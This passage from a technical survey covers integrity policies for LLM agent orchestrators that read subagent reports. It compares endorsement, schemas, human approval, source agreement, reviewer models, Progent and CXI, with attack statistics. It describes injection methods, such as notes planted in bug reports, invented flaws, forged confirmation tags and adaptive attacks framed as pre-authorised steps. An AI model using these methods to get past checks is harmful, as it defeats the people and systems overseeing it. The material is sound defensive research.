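where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. The rules covered so far never allow this.

Any orchestrator whose protected actions depend on Low reports needs an endorsement step. A decision to hold the release because of a Low report is itself Low, so the software refuses the hold whether the report is honest or false. The company could let Low decisions hold releases, but that would endorse every stranger's bug report unchecked. Programming languages that track information flow had the same problem. Askarov and Myers (2011) explain in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* that complete separation is too inflexible for realistic applications, so language designers added endorsement.

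APPA lets a company vouch for the data or for a single action. A *sanitizer* replaces the data with a cleaned version, which may have a higher level. A *ruling* allows one exact tool call without changing any label.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model for businesses in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their model includes a standard way to turn unreliable input into reliable data. Biba's strict policy has no such method.

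| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the bug-tracker example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data item | input that nobody has checked | a stranger's bug report |
| Constrained data item | data that the system must keep valid | the release settings, a list of accepted bugs |
| Transformation procedure | a certified program, the only means of changing constrained data | a program that takes an entry number, a severity and a component, and adds a bug to the list |
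| Integrity verification procedure | a check that the constrained data is valid | a nightly program that looks for held releases with no accepted bug behind them |

A transformation procedure may take unchecked input only if, for every possible value, it either turns the value into valid data or rejects it. The system also records which users may run which procedures on which data, and each procedure logs enough information to reconstruct what it did. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, so one dishonest employee can't both approve a loophole and use it.

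Biba's labels depend on where data came from. In Clark and Wilson's model, a number typed by a stranger can become reliable once a certified program has accepted it, because the label depends on which procedure last handled the data.

The words "every possible value" set a high standard. If a program takes three short fields, a tester may be able to try every combination, but nobody can do that for a language model that reads free text. Valid data can also be false. A bookkeeping program can ensure that every payment matches an invoice and that the accounts balance, and still pay a forged invoice.

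### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

An attacker who can influence endorsement can get their own text labeled High. Researchers first studied this problem for *declassification*, the counterpart of endorsement, which deliberately makes secret data less secret. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic note in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that many systems release sensitive information as part of their normal function, so forbidding all release isn't an option.

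*Robust declassification* requires that attackers be unable to influence which secrets a program releases or whether it releases them. As Cecchetti and colleagues explain, if one attack fails to reveal a secret, no other attack will reveal it either. Languages enforce this by allowing declassification only at points in a program that attackers can't influence.

The same condition should apply to endorsement. An orchestrator that has already read the stranger's bug report shouldn't decide whether to endorse it, choose the test it must pass, or word the question that an approver sees. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds that untrusted data must never be used as evidence of its own trustworthiness. If the bug report includes a line claiming that the security team has confirmed it, that line should carry no weight in the decision to endorse the report.

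Cecchetti and colleagues add a second condition, *transparent endorsement*, which forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. In their example, a password checker has to endorse a user's guess before comparing it with the password and releasing the result. If the program's rules let the guess contain secret data, faulty or malicious code could supply the password itself as the guess, and an attacker who doesn't know the password could log in.

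A subagent could cause the same failure. Suppose the company asks anyone who reports exposed accounts to prove the flaw by quoting a code stored in a test account. A subagent copies the code from the bug report into a form, and the orchestrator accepts a matching code as proof. If the subagent can also read the code in the company's records, a stranger could pass this check without opening the account, by adding a note to the bug report that instructs the subagent to fill in the correct code. To prevent this, the software should refuse to endorse a code from a subagent whose context contains the company's copy of it.

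Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of the two conditions *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can alter a malleable encrypted message to produce a related one. They illustrate the danger with a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can construct a bid equal to hers plus one, and he wins every time if the auctioneer endorses it.

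Neither condition tests whether information is true. A stranger who reports a made-up security hole has seen everything they wrote, so transparent endorsement does not exclude the report. The company still needs an endorser that checks the report itself.

### A fixed form for the report

APPA includes an endorser of this kind, called *attest-schema*. A schema describes the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. The parent agent sets the schema before its isolated child reads anything untrusted, so untrusted content can't influence it. The schema may include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits, choices from fixed lists, and collections of limited size, but not free text. The software checks the child's answer against the schema and discards the rest of the child's conversation.

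In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, a support agent reads a public issue tracker through such a child and gets back a ticket number, a severity and a component. If the software company's tracker has 500 entries, four severities and 16 components, the child can return

500 × 4 × 16 = 32,000 different messages,

which is log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. By comparison, a free-text summary might have 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry up to

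200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits.

That is an upper limit, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish. Even so, the schema reduces the maximum by a factor of about 220. It also leaves no room for a sentence telling the orchestrator to email customers, or for the link the attacker wants them to open. Ten calls could carry 150 bits, but the orchestrator would have to know how to decode the bits.

However, a stranger who fools the child can still choose the most harmful of the 32,000 messages. Suppose entry 212 is the misaligned button, entry 317 is the login flaw, and the orchestrator holds the release for any critical bug:

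| The child returns | The orchestrator's response |
|---|---|
| 317, critical, login | holds the release, correctly |
| 212, critical, login | holds a sound release and sends the login team a misaligned button |
| 317, minor, display | lets the login flaw go out and sends it to the wrong team |

All three messages fit the schema. If M is the set of allowed messages, the damage an attacker can do in one call is

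max over m in M of harm(action(m)).

Whether to endorse a report depends on the worst message it could carry, not on the number of possible messages. Reducing the components from 16 to 8 would remove one bit but leave the worst case unchanged. Removing "critical" from the severities would prevent false holds, but also honest ones. Checking what each value can trigger is therefore more useful than counting bits. The company could use the form to choose which team gets the bug, and ask for further evidence before a hold.

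Kravchenko and colleagues state that their check covers the form of an answer, not its accuracy. They leave the company to decide whether an answer in the right form deserves the parent's integrity level. If the company doesn't grant that level, the answer stays untrusted, and an orchestrator that reads it drops to a lower integrity level. In their support-agent example the parent keeps its level, so somebody must already have decided to grant it to the answer. The company also has to decide who may see the answer, because even 15 bits can reveal a secret, and to make sure that its tool descriptions, sanitizers and checking code are correct.

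### A valid answer can still be wrong

Qu and colleagues' paper-review agent shows the difference between a report's form and its content. Suppose the agent must return a whole number from 1 to 10, and a boast in the paper moves the score from 5 to 8. Both scores fit the schema, and the attacker needs at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits.

This agent lacks what Qu and colleagues call *judgment integrity*, the property that irrelevant additions leave a decision unchanged. Qu and colleagues say that filters that remove injected instructions can help when the manipulation takes the form of an instruction, but offer no guarantee. These filters would not catch a boast that contains no instruction.

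The company could test for this by adding boasts and alarming language to old bug reports and counting how often the subagent changes the severity. Few changes would be reassuring, though the test couldn't cover every phrase an attacker might try.

Even perfect judgment integrity wouldn't make the answer true. An invented security hole is relevant to the judgment, because a correct reasoner who had only the bug report would also call the bug critical. To find out whether the login page really exposes accounts, somebody has to check something other than the stranger's text.

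### Human approval

A person can endorse a low-integrity report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that can ask its user to endorse hidden text before reading it. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the agent reads it without losing authority.

Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each needing a protected action. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, it has to ask the user for approval ten times, but if the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten jobs after asking once.

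Asking the user a single question, whether to endorse the email, is convenient, but the user vouches for much more than when approving a payment, where the payee and the amount are visible. Endorsing the email means vouching for everything in it, including an eleventh job near the bottom that the user may not have noticed. The agent can also use the email for other purposes later.

Prudentia doesn't offer blanket declassification, because whether to release private information depends on the situation. The same objection seems to apply to blanket endorsement, since an email may be a good source for a list of jobs but a poor one for a bank account number.

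Approving single actions is more precise. In APPA, the software writes out the exact call for the approver, so the model can't describe one action and carry out another. The approval works once and doesn't raise the orchestrator's integrity level, so the next protected action needs its own approval. Louck's design ties an approval to the tool, the value, the amount, a single-use number and the time. If an attacker changes the payee between the approval and the payment, the approval no longer matches and the software refuses the payment.

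Precision doesn't help if the approver isn't paying attention. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns of *confirmation fatigue*, in which people start approving frequent prompts without thinking. Attackers may also be able to manipulate what the approver sees. The paper suggests showing where the data came from and how far the system trusts it, but leaves the design of such prompts to future work. Its experiments don't test human judgement, because they assume a person would stop any harmful call caused by prompt injection.

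At the software company, the prompt might be "Hold Thursday's release? Entry 317 reports exposed accounts." If the staff member goes only by this, they rely on the stranger's claim as much as the orchestrator would. They are less likely than a model to obey a hidden instruction, but no better able to recognise an invented flaw. Their approval is worth much more if they first try to reproduce the flaw with two test accounts.

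### Agreement between independent sources

Software can sometimes check a claim against other sources without involving a person. Louck's system, TMA-NM, does this for an agent's long-term memory, the notes it saves in one session and uses in another.

Louck identifies three ways in which an attacker's text can come to look trustworthy there. The agent may rewrite it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several copies to suggest a consensus. TMA-NM keeps the untrusted label through rewriting and repetition, and doesn't count untrusted copies as confirmation. Before a protected action, it works as follows:

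1. The software identifies the value that matters for security, such as the account number for a payment.
2. If no untrusted item in memory suggested that value, it allows the action.
3. If one did, it looks for independent trusted sources that confirm the value, and allows the action if there are at least two.
4. Otherwise, it requires the user's fresh approval of that exact action.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators, and no shared upstream data. A company's own supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

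Louck tested the rule on three models by letting the attacker take over some of the trusted sources. The last two columns give the attack success rate.

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Simple count | Count that also checks independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| two, independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| two, under the same administration | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| two, independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

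An attacker is much less likely to compromise two sources if they are independent. As a rough example, suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each source. If the sources are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If they also share a supplier that the attacker has a 0.5% chance of compromising, the chance rises to about 0.005 + 0.0001, or 0.51%. That is about 50 times higher, almost entirely because of the shared supplier.

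TMA-NM also gives some evidence that endorsement is worth having. When Louck removed the rule for raising an item's authority in tests on eight models, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. No attacks succeeded with or without the rule. Louck wrote the test scenarios and designed some of the legitimate tasks to need outside information, so the drop might be larger or smaller in practice. Louck excludes communication between agents, so applying the rule to subagents' reports is an extrapolation.

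For subagents, the rule would mean that 20 reports based on the same public tracker provide no confirmations, however well they agree. Forged confirmations wouldn't count either. Louck's attackers added phrases such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to their text, but TMA-NM ignored them because it counts confirmations by origin.

The rule suits facts that trusted systems already hold. A supplier's account number should be in the company's records, and the bank can confirm whose account it is. A newly discovered login flaw, however, isn't in any existing record. The company could run its own login test as one source and perhaps use its server logs as another. But if a subagent writes the test by following the stranger's instructions, the result is Low. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often routine actions have two independent sources. When they don't, the system has to ask the user, which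 brings in all the weaknesses of human approval.

An attacker can also influence which true claims get confirmed. A stranger could report a real but trivial flaw, and two honest sources would confirm that it exists. The sources need to confirm the claim that justifies the action, in this case that the flaw exposes customers' accounts.

### A second model as reviewer

A company might instead have a second model read each report and decide whether the orchestrator may trust it. The model could work overnight and assess free text, which a schema check would reject.

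Biba's rules apply to a reviewing model as they do to any other agent. The reviewer either may not read a Low report or falls to Low by reading one, which makes its verdict Low too. For the verdict to raise the report's level, the company has to exempt the reviewer from the rule, much as Fraser exempted pump in LOMAC.

Reading Low data doesn't by itself rule out a model reviewer, since the program that checks a schema and the staff member who approves a hold also read it. Endorsement is always an exception to Biba's rules, so the company needs a good reason to trust whoever or whatever gets the exception. A schema checker can be a short program that meets Clark and Wilson's standard, because people can verify how it handles every possible input. Nobody can verify a person that way, but a person can investigate the claim and take responsibility for the decision. A model that only reads the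 report has neither advantage, and the stranger can tailor the report to the reviewer.

Louck tested a reviewer that ran on the same model as the agent and checked the agent's memory for malicious items. Averaged over eight models, it reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%, but results varied widely by model. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the reviewer, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed as many tasks as before. GPT-5 Chat flagged nothing, so it gave no protection. Disguised attacks succeeded more often than blatant ones (12.2% versus 6.5%).

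In a smaller test, three models rated each item's maliciousness from 0 to 100, and the software blocked items according to a threshold. The attackers in this test used the three methods of making their text look trustworthy.

| Blocking threshold | Attack success rate | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

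No threshold stopped every attack while allowing every legitimate action, because many malicious items looked as harmless as the honest ones. The test had only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, and Louck was comparing the reviewers with his own rival design. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, especially with tools to investigate a claim. Qu and colleagues raise a more general concern. They discuss TaskShield, in which a model checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal, and point out that attackers can also target the checking model.

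A second reviewer adds less protection than it seems to. Two models that read the same bug report share an upstream source, so they aren't independent in Louck's sense. If they are copies of the same model, text that fools one will probably fool the other.

A company that still wants a model reviewer can limit what the reviewer may approve. Kravchenko and colleagues accept that a model may make mistakes, so APPA lets it approve actions but requires the company to define in advance which ones. The software company could let its reviewer approve a hold, which a person can lift in the morning, but never an email to customers.

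The company could also let the reviewer block actions but not approve them. A stranger who fooled the reviewer could then block a legitimate action or get a harmful one past it, but couldn't give the orchestrator new authority.

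## Letting the orchestrator read everything and checking its actions

Endorsement requires someone to vouch for a report before it can influence a protected action. A company could instead let the orchestrator keep its High level while reading any report, and have software check only what the orchestrator does. Biba described an early version of this in his paper for MITRE and called it the *ring policy*, because it resembles the protection rings in the hardware of Multics, the operating system his project was trying to secure.

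### Biba's ring policy

The ring policy keeps two of the strict policy's rules. A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), and a subject s₁ may invoke a subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁). Subjects may read anything, and integrity levels never change. Biba thought this made a system much more flexible but gave weaker assurance, particularly against indirect sabotage, in which a subject reads bad data and acts on it.

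The proof about chains of intermediaries no longer works. Under the strict and low-water mark policies, every link in a chain gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ), so information can't move upwards. Under the ring policy, a link gives only

il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).

If a High orchestrator reads a Low bug report and then changes the High release settings, this inequality holds even though a stranger's text has influenced the settings. The policy guarantees that whoever changed the settings had a high enough level, but it guarantees nothing about their reasons for the change.

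Biba therefore made each program responsible for checking what it reads, and he wanted some form of program verification to confirm that it did. Such verification is realistic for a program that reads a number from an untrusted file and rejects anything outside a fixed range. Nobody can yet verify a language model in this way, so an orchestrator can't meet the condition Biba attached to the policy.

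Under the invocation rule, a Low subagent can't send a message to a High orchestrator, but it can leave its report in a Low file, which the orchestrator may open. The Multics hardware was less strict and let a less privileged procedure call a more privileged one if the caller's ring fell within a permitted range. A company could make a similar exception that lets a subagent send a fixed signal when it has finished.

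In the bug-tracker example, the ring policy stops the subagent from emailing customers but doesn't stop the orchestrator from doing so after it reads the attacker's note. Any company that restricts its subagents but not its orchestrator has roughly the same problem. Newer systems still let the orchestrator read everything, but they check its actions.

### Progent's rules for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker follows a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. For the bug tracker, the list might be:

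- allow reading any entry in the tracker;
- allow assigning an entry to any team on the company's list;
- allow holding a release, if it is Thursday's release.

The checker applies "forbid" rules first and "allow" rules next, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. Nothing on this list covers customer emails, so the checker blocks them. By default, it gives the agent an error message with the reason, and the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

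A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. This is sometimes too early to know what the task needs. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email. The agent has to open the email before it learns that it must also read other emails and post a summary on Slack.

Progent therefore lets the model propose a new list after a tool returns a result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that list P allows. A solver, which is an ordinary program for checking logical formulas, tests whether

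A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where P′ is the proposed list. If this holds, the new list adds no permissions, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone or something has to approve it. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. An attacker's note might persuade the model to propose a rule allowing customer emails, but the solver will notice that the rule adds a permission.

Much then depends on how expansions are approved. A company can have Progent refuse them all, accept them all or ask a person. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The first list alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before seeing any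 untrusted text. Only 6% of the proposed updates on AgentDojo needed approval. All these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen its restrictions when a tool result contains an attacker's text. The solver should catch any such loosening, so the main danger is approvers who accept everything. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write.

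Progent doesn't record where an argument came from, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. This makes it closer to the ring policy than to taint tracking. It differs from the ring policy mainly because the orchestrator's permissions depend on the task, so the orchestrator can't email customers unless the task calls for it. But an orchestrator that is allowed to hold Thursday's release could still hold it for a bad reason. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. They also exclude attacks on the text an agent writes.

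Rules about arguments work best when a tool has separate, clearly defined fields. A shell tool takes one string, which may contain several commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites a March 2026 fault in which Claude Code checked only the first command in a chain against its list of forbidden commands. If an agent can also run programs in a language such as Python, a rule that looks for patterns in the command may miss what the program does.

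### Context-to-Execution Integrity

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that tracks what influenced each part of a tool call. CXI lets a model read *writable context*, meaning any text that an attacker could have written or influenced, including messages from other agents. A subagent's report therefore has no authority by default. The orchestrator can use it as evidence, but the report can't by itself determine, authorize or trigger a protected action.

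CXI checks authority separately for the values in a call, for the effect of the call and for the call itself.

| Check | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field authority | a trusted source chose each protected value, or trusted code approved it for that field | the request and the release calendar determine which release to hold |
| Exact-effect authority | trusted code approved the precise change that the call will make | a code fix changes only the approved lines in the approved version |
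| Invocation authority | policy permits this call at this time | a bug report can't cause the orchestrator to send an email twice |

Some values have to come from writable context. An error log may be the only place that names the faulty file, for instance. CXI handles this with a *typed release*, in which trusted code checks a value and approves it for one field. If W is writable context, D a typed release and X a protected field, the rule is

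W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

A typed release endorses one value for use in one place. A file path that passes the check can fill the "file path" field, but it can't choose the tool or become part of a command. If a stranger's text contains the word "approved", the word can appear in a comment but never in the field that records approval. Writable context can influence the decision to make the call only through a release for that purpose.

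Exact-effect authority is for payloads such as code changes, database commands and configuration files, where a valid-looking value can do almost anything. For a code change, CXI records the starting version, the files, and their contents before and after. The approval isn't valid for another version of the code.

Suppose the orchestrator wants to apply a fix for the login flaw. CXI would proceed as follows:

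1. It puts the proposed call into a standard form, called a manifest, which identifies the tool, the values, the exact change and the current state of the code.
2. It checks that every protected value has a trusted source or a matching typed release.
3. It checks that trusted code has authorised this exact change.
4. It checks for a permission to make this particular call.
5. It uses up the permission, so the orchestrator can't repeat the call with it, and issues a temporary pass.
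6. It makes the change only with that pass.

All the approvals refer to the same manifest. If anything in the call changes after the checks, the approvals no longer match and CXI refuses the call.

Tracking influence is harder than tracking text. A tool's name may come from a trusted list even though a stranger's note led the model to pick it. CXI attributes that choice to the stranger. Since nobody can reliably tell what influenced a model, CXI controls the model's input for each protected field. If the company runs the model itself, the software can generate each of these fields from a separate prompt that contains only trusted data and typed releases. If a supplier hosts the model, one call reads everything and extracts facts, and another call fills in the protected fields without access to the raw text.

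This differs greatly from the ring policy. The orchestrator as a whole reads everything, but the model call that chooses a protected value may not read down. CXI in effect applies Biba's strict reading rule to individual fields rather than to the agent.

### What the CXI tests measured

Santos-Grueiro's main test of the full system used 400 episodes in which agents worked on software repositories. The agents completed 231 (58%) safely. The model's output was malformed in another 73, CXI didn't authorise the change in 61, and in the remaining 35 CXI authorised and made a change that failed to complete the task. No call went through without the required authority.

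CXI also admitted no unauthorised calls among its 204 admitted actions on AgentDojo. The test's 720 episodes and 199 safe completions cover six defence conditions, so they don't give a completion rate for CXI.

The models often proposed values that CXI had to block. In one set of adversarial cases, open-weight models proposed an unauthorised value 196 times out of 300, and a prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67. In a similar test, prompting reduced the count for hosted models from 85 out of 400 to none. Prompting evidently helps, but it was not enough for the open-weight models.

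Another test suggests that tracking the origin of arguments isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro built simplified versions of other defences and ran them on 20 attack cases. A version that checked the origin of each argument stopped 12, while CXI stopped all 20. Some of the attacks it missed used acceptable arguments in calls that nobody had authorised the agent to make. Because the other defences were simplified and one researcher designed both CXI and the cases, the comparison is better evidence for having the extra checks than for CXI's superiority over the real systems.

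Santos-Grueiro counts a call as unauthorised if it breaks the policy, and CXI is ordinary code written to refuse such calls. The absence of unauthorised calls therefore mainly shows that the code works, and doesn't show that the policy was right. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields between them, initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe. Some policies missed payloads that could have effects, and others approved values too broadly. Santos-Grueiro's final policies had no remaining blockers, but a company writing its own would probably make similar mistakes. It would also have to send every consequential action through CXI, because CXI can't check an email that the orchestrator sends by another route.

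### A deliberate attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested most defences of this type against fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and designs attacks to get past it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on Progent.

Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that also wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three of AgentDojo's simulated applications and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. It targeted the model that updates the rules, because the checker is ordinary code that persuasive wording can't affect.

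| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions there even without a defence. Without those results, the mean attack success rate was about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

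A defence can also lower attack success by stopping the agent from doing much. That may explain part of the Slack result, where the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks under Progent, but it doesn't explain the banking result, where the agent completed as many as before.

Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording of their adaptive attack made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one defence on one weak model with a small sample, and dropped AgentDojo's travel application because the agent got stuck in long loops. They didn't try attacks automatically optimised using the model's internal workings, or attacks that use only permitted tools. They describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

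That last omission matters most for an orchestrator. An attacker who wants to delay a release doesn't need to get past Progent if the rules already allow a hold. The study's results are still consistent with those of Progent's own developers, whose adaptive attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Both results suggest that tricking a model into proposing new permissions is a poor way to attack Progent.

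### Do models now resist injection well enough?

If models reliably ignored injected instructions, a company might be able to use the plain ring policy without writing rules for every tool. There is some evidence that recent models do ignore them. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. With policy enforcement off, every model resisted all 105 attacks. GPT-4o's undefended failure rate in the Progent tests, 39.9% across all of AgentDojo, now looks very dated. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests.

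AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public, and results against fixed attacks can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports breaking twelve defences, including two that rely on prompting. Spotlighting uses special markers to tell the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. When a program repeatedly revised the attacks in response to the results, they succeeded more than 95% of the time. People also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching in a competition with over 500 participants.

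Nasr and colleagues tested defences added to models from 2025 or earlier, so the 95% figure is not an estimate for today's models. But their results mean that a perfect score against fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

OpenAI has since built such an attacker, GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks on other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI found its earlier models highly vulnerable to it. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, GPT-Red also consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.4, which had resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks.

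OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this model fails a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a direct prompt injection benchmark. That is a big improvement in four months, but the figure doesn't give an absolute failure rate. It also covers only direct injection, whereas a subagent's report exposes the orchestrator to indirect injection.

Small failure rates still matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious bug report had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a stranger who filed 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the risk can grow more slowly, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

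ELBA doesn't rely on its models' perfect score either, and also tests what happens when an attacker takes over a subagent. A rule outside the model is useful in that case because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

Better resistance does weaken the case for strict rules where mistakes are easy to fix. A company could reasonably trust a current model to assign bug reports, since someone can correct a wrong assignment in a minute. It would be unwise to trust the model alone with an email to every customer, especially when the task doesn't require an email and blocking it would do no harm.

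Even a model that ignored every injected instruction could still believe in an invented security hole.

### Action checks in the bug tracker

Suppose the staff member makes the usual request, and the orchestrator reads the subagent's report in full. It might then try any of these actions:

| Attempted action | Ring policy | Progent | CXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the attacker's link to customers | allowed | blocked, since no rule allows it | blocked, since nobody authorised the call |
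| Hold every future release | allowed | blocked, if the rule names Thursday's release | blocked, since no trusted source chose those releases |
| Assign the misaligned button to the login team as the most serious bug | allowed | allowed | allowed, if typed releases cover the entry number and the team |
| Hold Thursday's release because of an invented security hole | allowed | allowed | depends on what may trigger a hold |
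| Hold Thursday's release because of the real login flaw | allowed | allowed | depends on what may trigger a hold |

Progent and CXI both stop the most damaging actions, and the orchestrator can still read the report and explain it to the staff member. This improves on the low-water mark policy, under which the orchestrator would lose the right to hold any release as soon as it opened the report.

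Neither system can tell the invented security hole from the real one by the call alone, because the two calls are identical. Under CXI, the company has to decide what may authorise a hold. If it accepts any report that classes the bug as critical, a stranger can trigger a hold by inventing a flaw. If it instead requires that its own login test expose another account, only the real flaw will trigger a hold. Progent's rules can't express that requirement directly, because they cover only the tool and its arguments, but the company could build the test into the tool that holds releases.

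Some flaws will have no ready-made test. For these, the company could let an untested report trigger a hold but use CXI's invocation check to limit the damage. The company might issue one hold permission per release and have the tool lift each hold at nine the next morning unless a person extends it. A stranger who kept inventing security holes could then delay each release by one night.

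## What the rules cost in completed tasks

All of these rules block some legitimate work as well as attacks. Under the low-water mark policy, an orchestrator that reads a bug report can no longer hold a release, whether the report is genuine or forged. Researchers measure this loss as a fall in *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks a system completes. In tests published since 2025, the fall ranges from less than one percentage point to more than 70.

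### What a fair measurement needs

A fair test runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the rule. Ideally, the surrounding software also stays the same, because hiding text from the model can confuse it and make it fail tasks even if the rule never blocks anything.

A test of the rule also needs attacks that work when the rule is off. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly for this reason. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of AgentDojo's injected instructions in 160 undefended runs on office tasks, whereas GPT-4o had complied 31% of the time. Even a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly with Luna on those tasks.

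Evaluations also need to count human approvals, because an agent that asks a person before every payment may complete as many tasks as an unrestricted one but takes up that person's time.

| Test | Rule on and off with the same model | Attack success with the rule off | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, with subagents taken over | yes | 16–42% | not counted |
| FIDES on AgentDojo | yes | 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent | not counted |
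| SPA on AgentDojo | yes | below 1% | not counted |
| APPA on Bench-Corp | yes | 30–38% | not counted |
| Prudentia on AgentDojo | yes | not measured | counted, but simulated |
| Prudentia on WASP | yes | 15–61% | counted, but simulated |

### ELBA with its subagents taken over

ELBA's test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks is the closest anyone has come to testing a low-water mark rule on an orchestrator with subagents.

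All four models ignored AgentDojo's attacks even without the policy, so ELBA's developers simulated a successful attack. In ELBA, a subagent reads each piece of outside data, and its prompt contains a task followed by the data. Whenever the data contained "TODO:", which marks AgentDojo's direct attacks, the developers removed the task, so the subagent received the attacker's text as its entire prompt.

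The Slack tasks pair each of 21 user requests with each of five attacks, making 105 pairs. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives results out of 735 for each model, or seven runs of every pair.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the policy | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with the policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 310 (42%) | 523 (71.2%) | 351 (47.8%) | 23.4 points |
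| Claude Opus 4.8 | 275 (37%) | 557 (75.8%) | 312 (42.4%) | 33.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 (16%) | 558 (75.9%) | 338 (46.0%) | 29.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 195 (27%) | 494 (67.2%) | 294 (40.0%) | 27.2 points |

With the policy on, no attack succeeded against any model. AgentDojo's scoring flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs, but the developers checked each one and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which leaked nothing.

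The loss is smaller if we count only tasks that the agent completed safely. Without the policy, Opus 4.7 completed 523 tasks and carried out 310 attacks. The total, 833, is 98 more than the number of runs, so it did both in at least 98 runs. That leaves at most 425 runs that were complete and safe, compared with 351 under the policy, so the policy lowered Opus 4.7's safe completion rate by no more than 10 points. The same calculation gives at most 20 points for Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, it doesn't rule out the full loss in the table.

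The policy also reduces the number of tasks completed when nobody attacks. Opus 4.7 completed 18 of the 21 tasks with the policy off and 10 with it on. Opus 4.8 fell from 16 to 9, GPT-5.4 from 16 to 10, and Sonnet 5 from 14 to 8.

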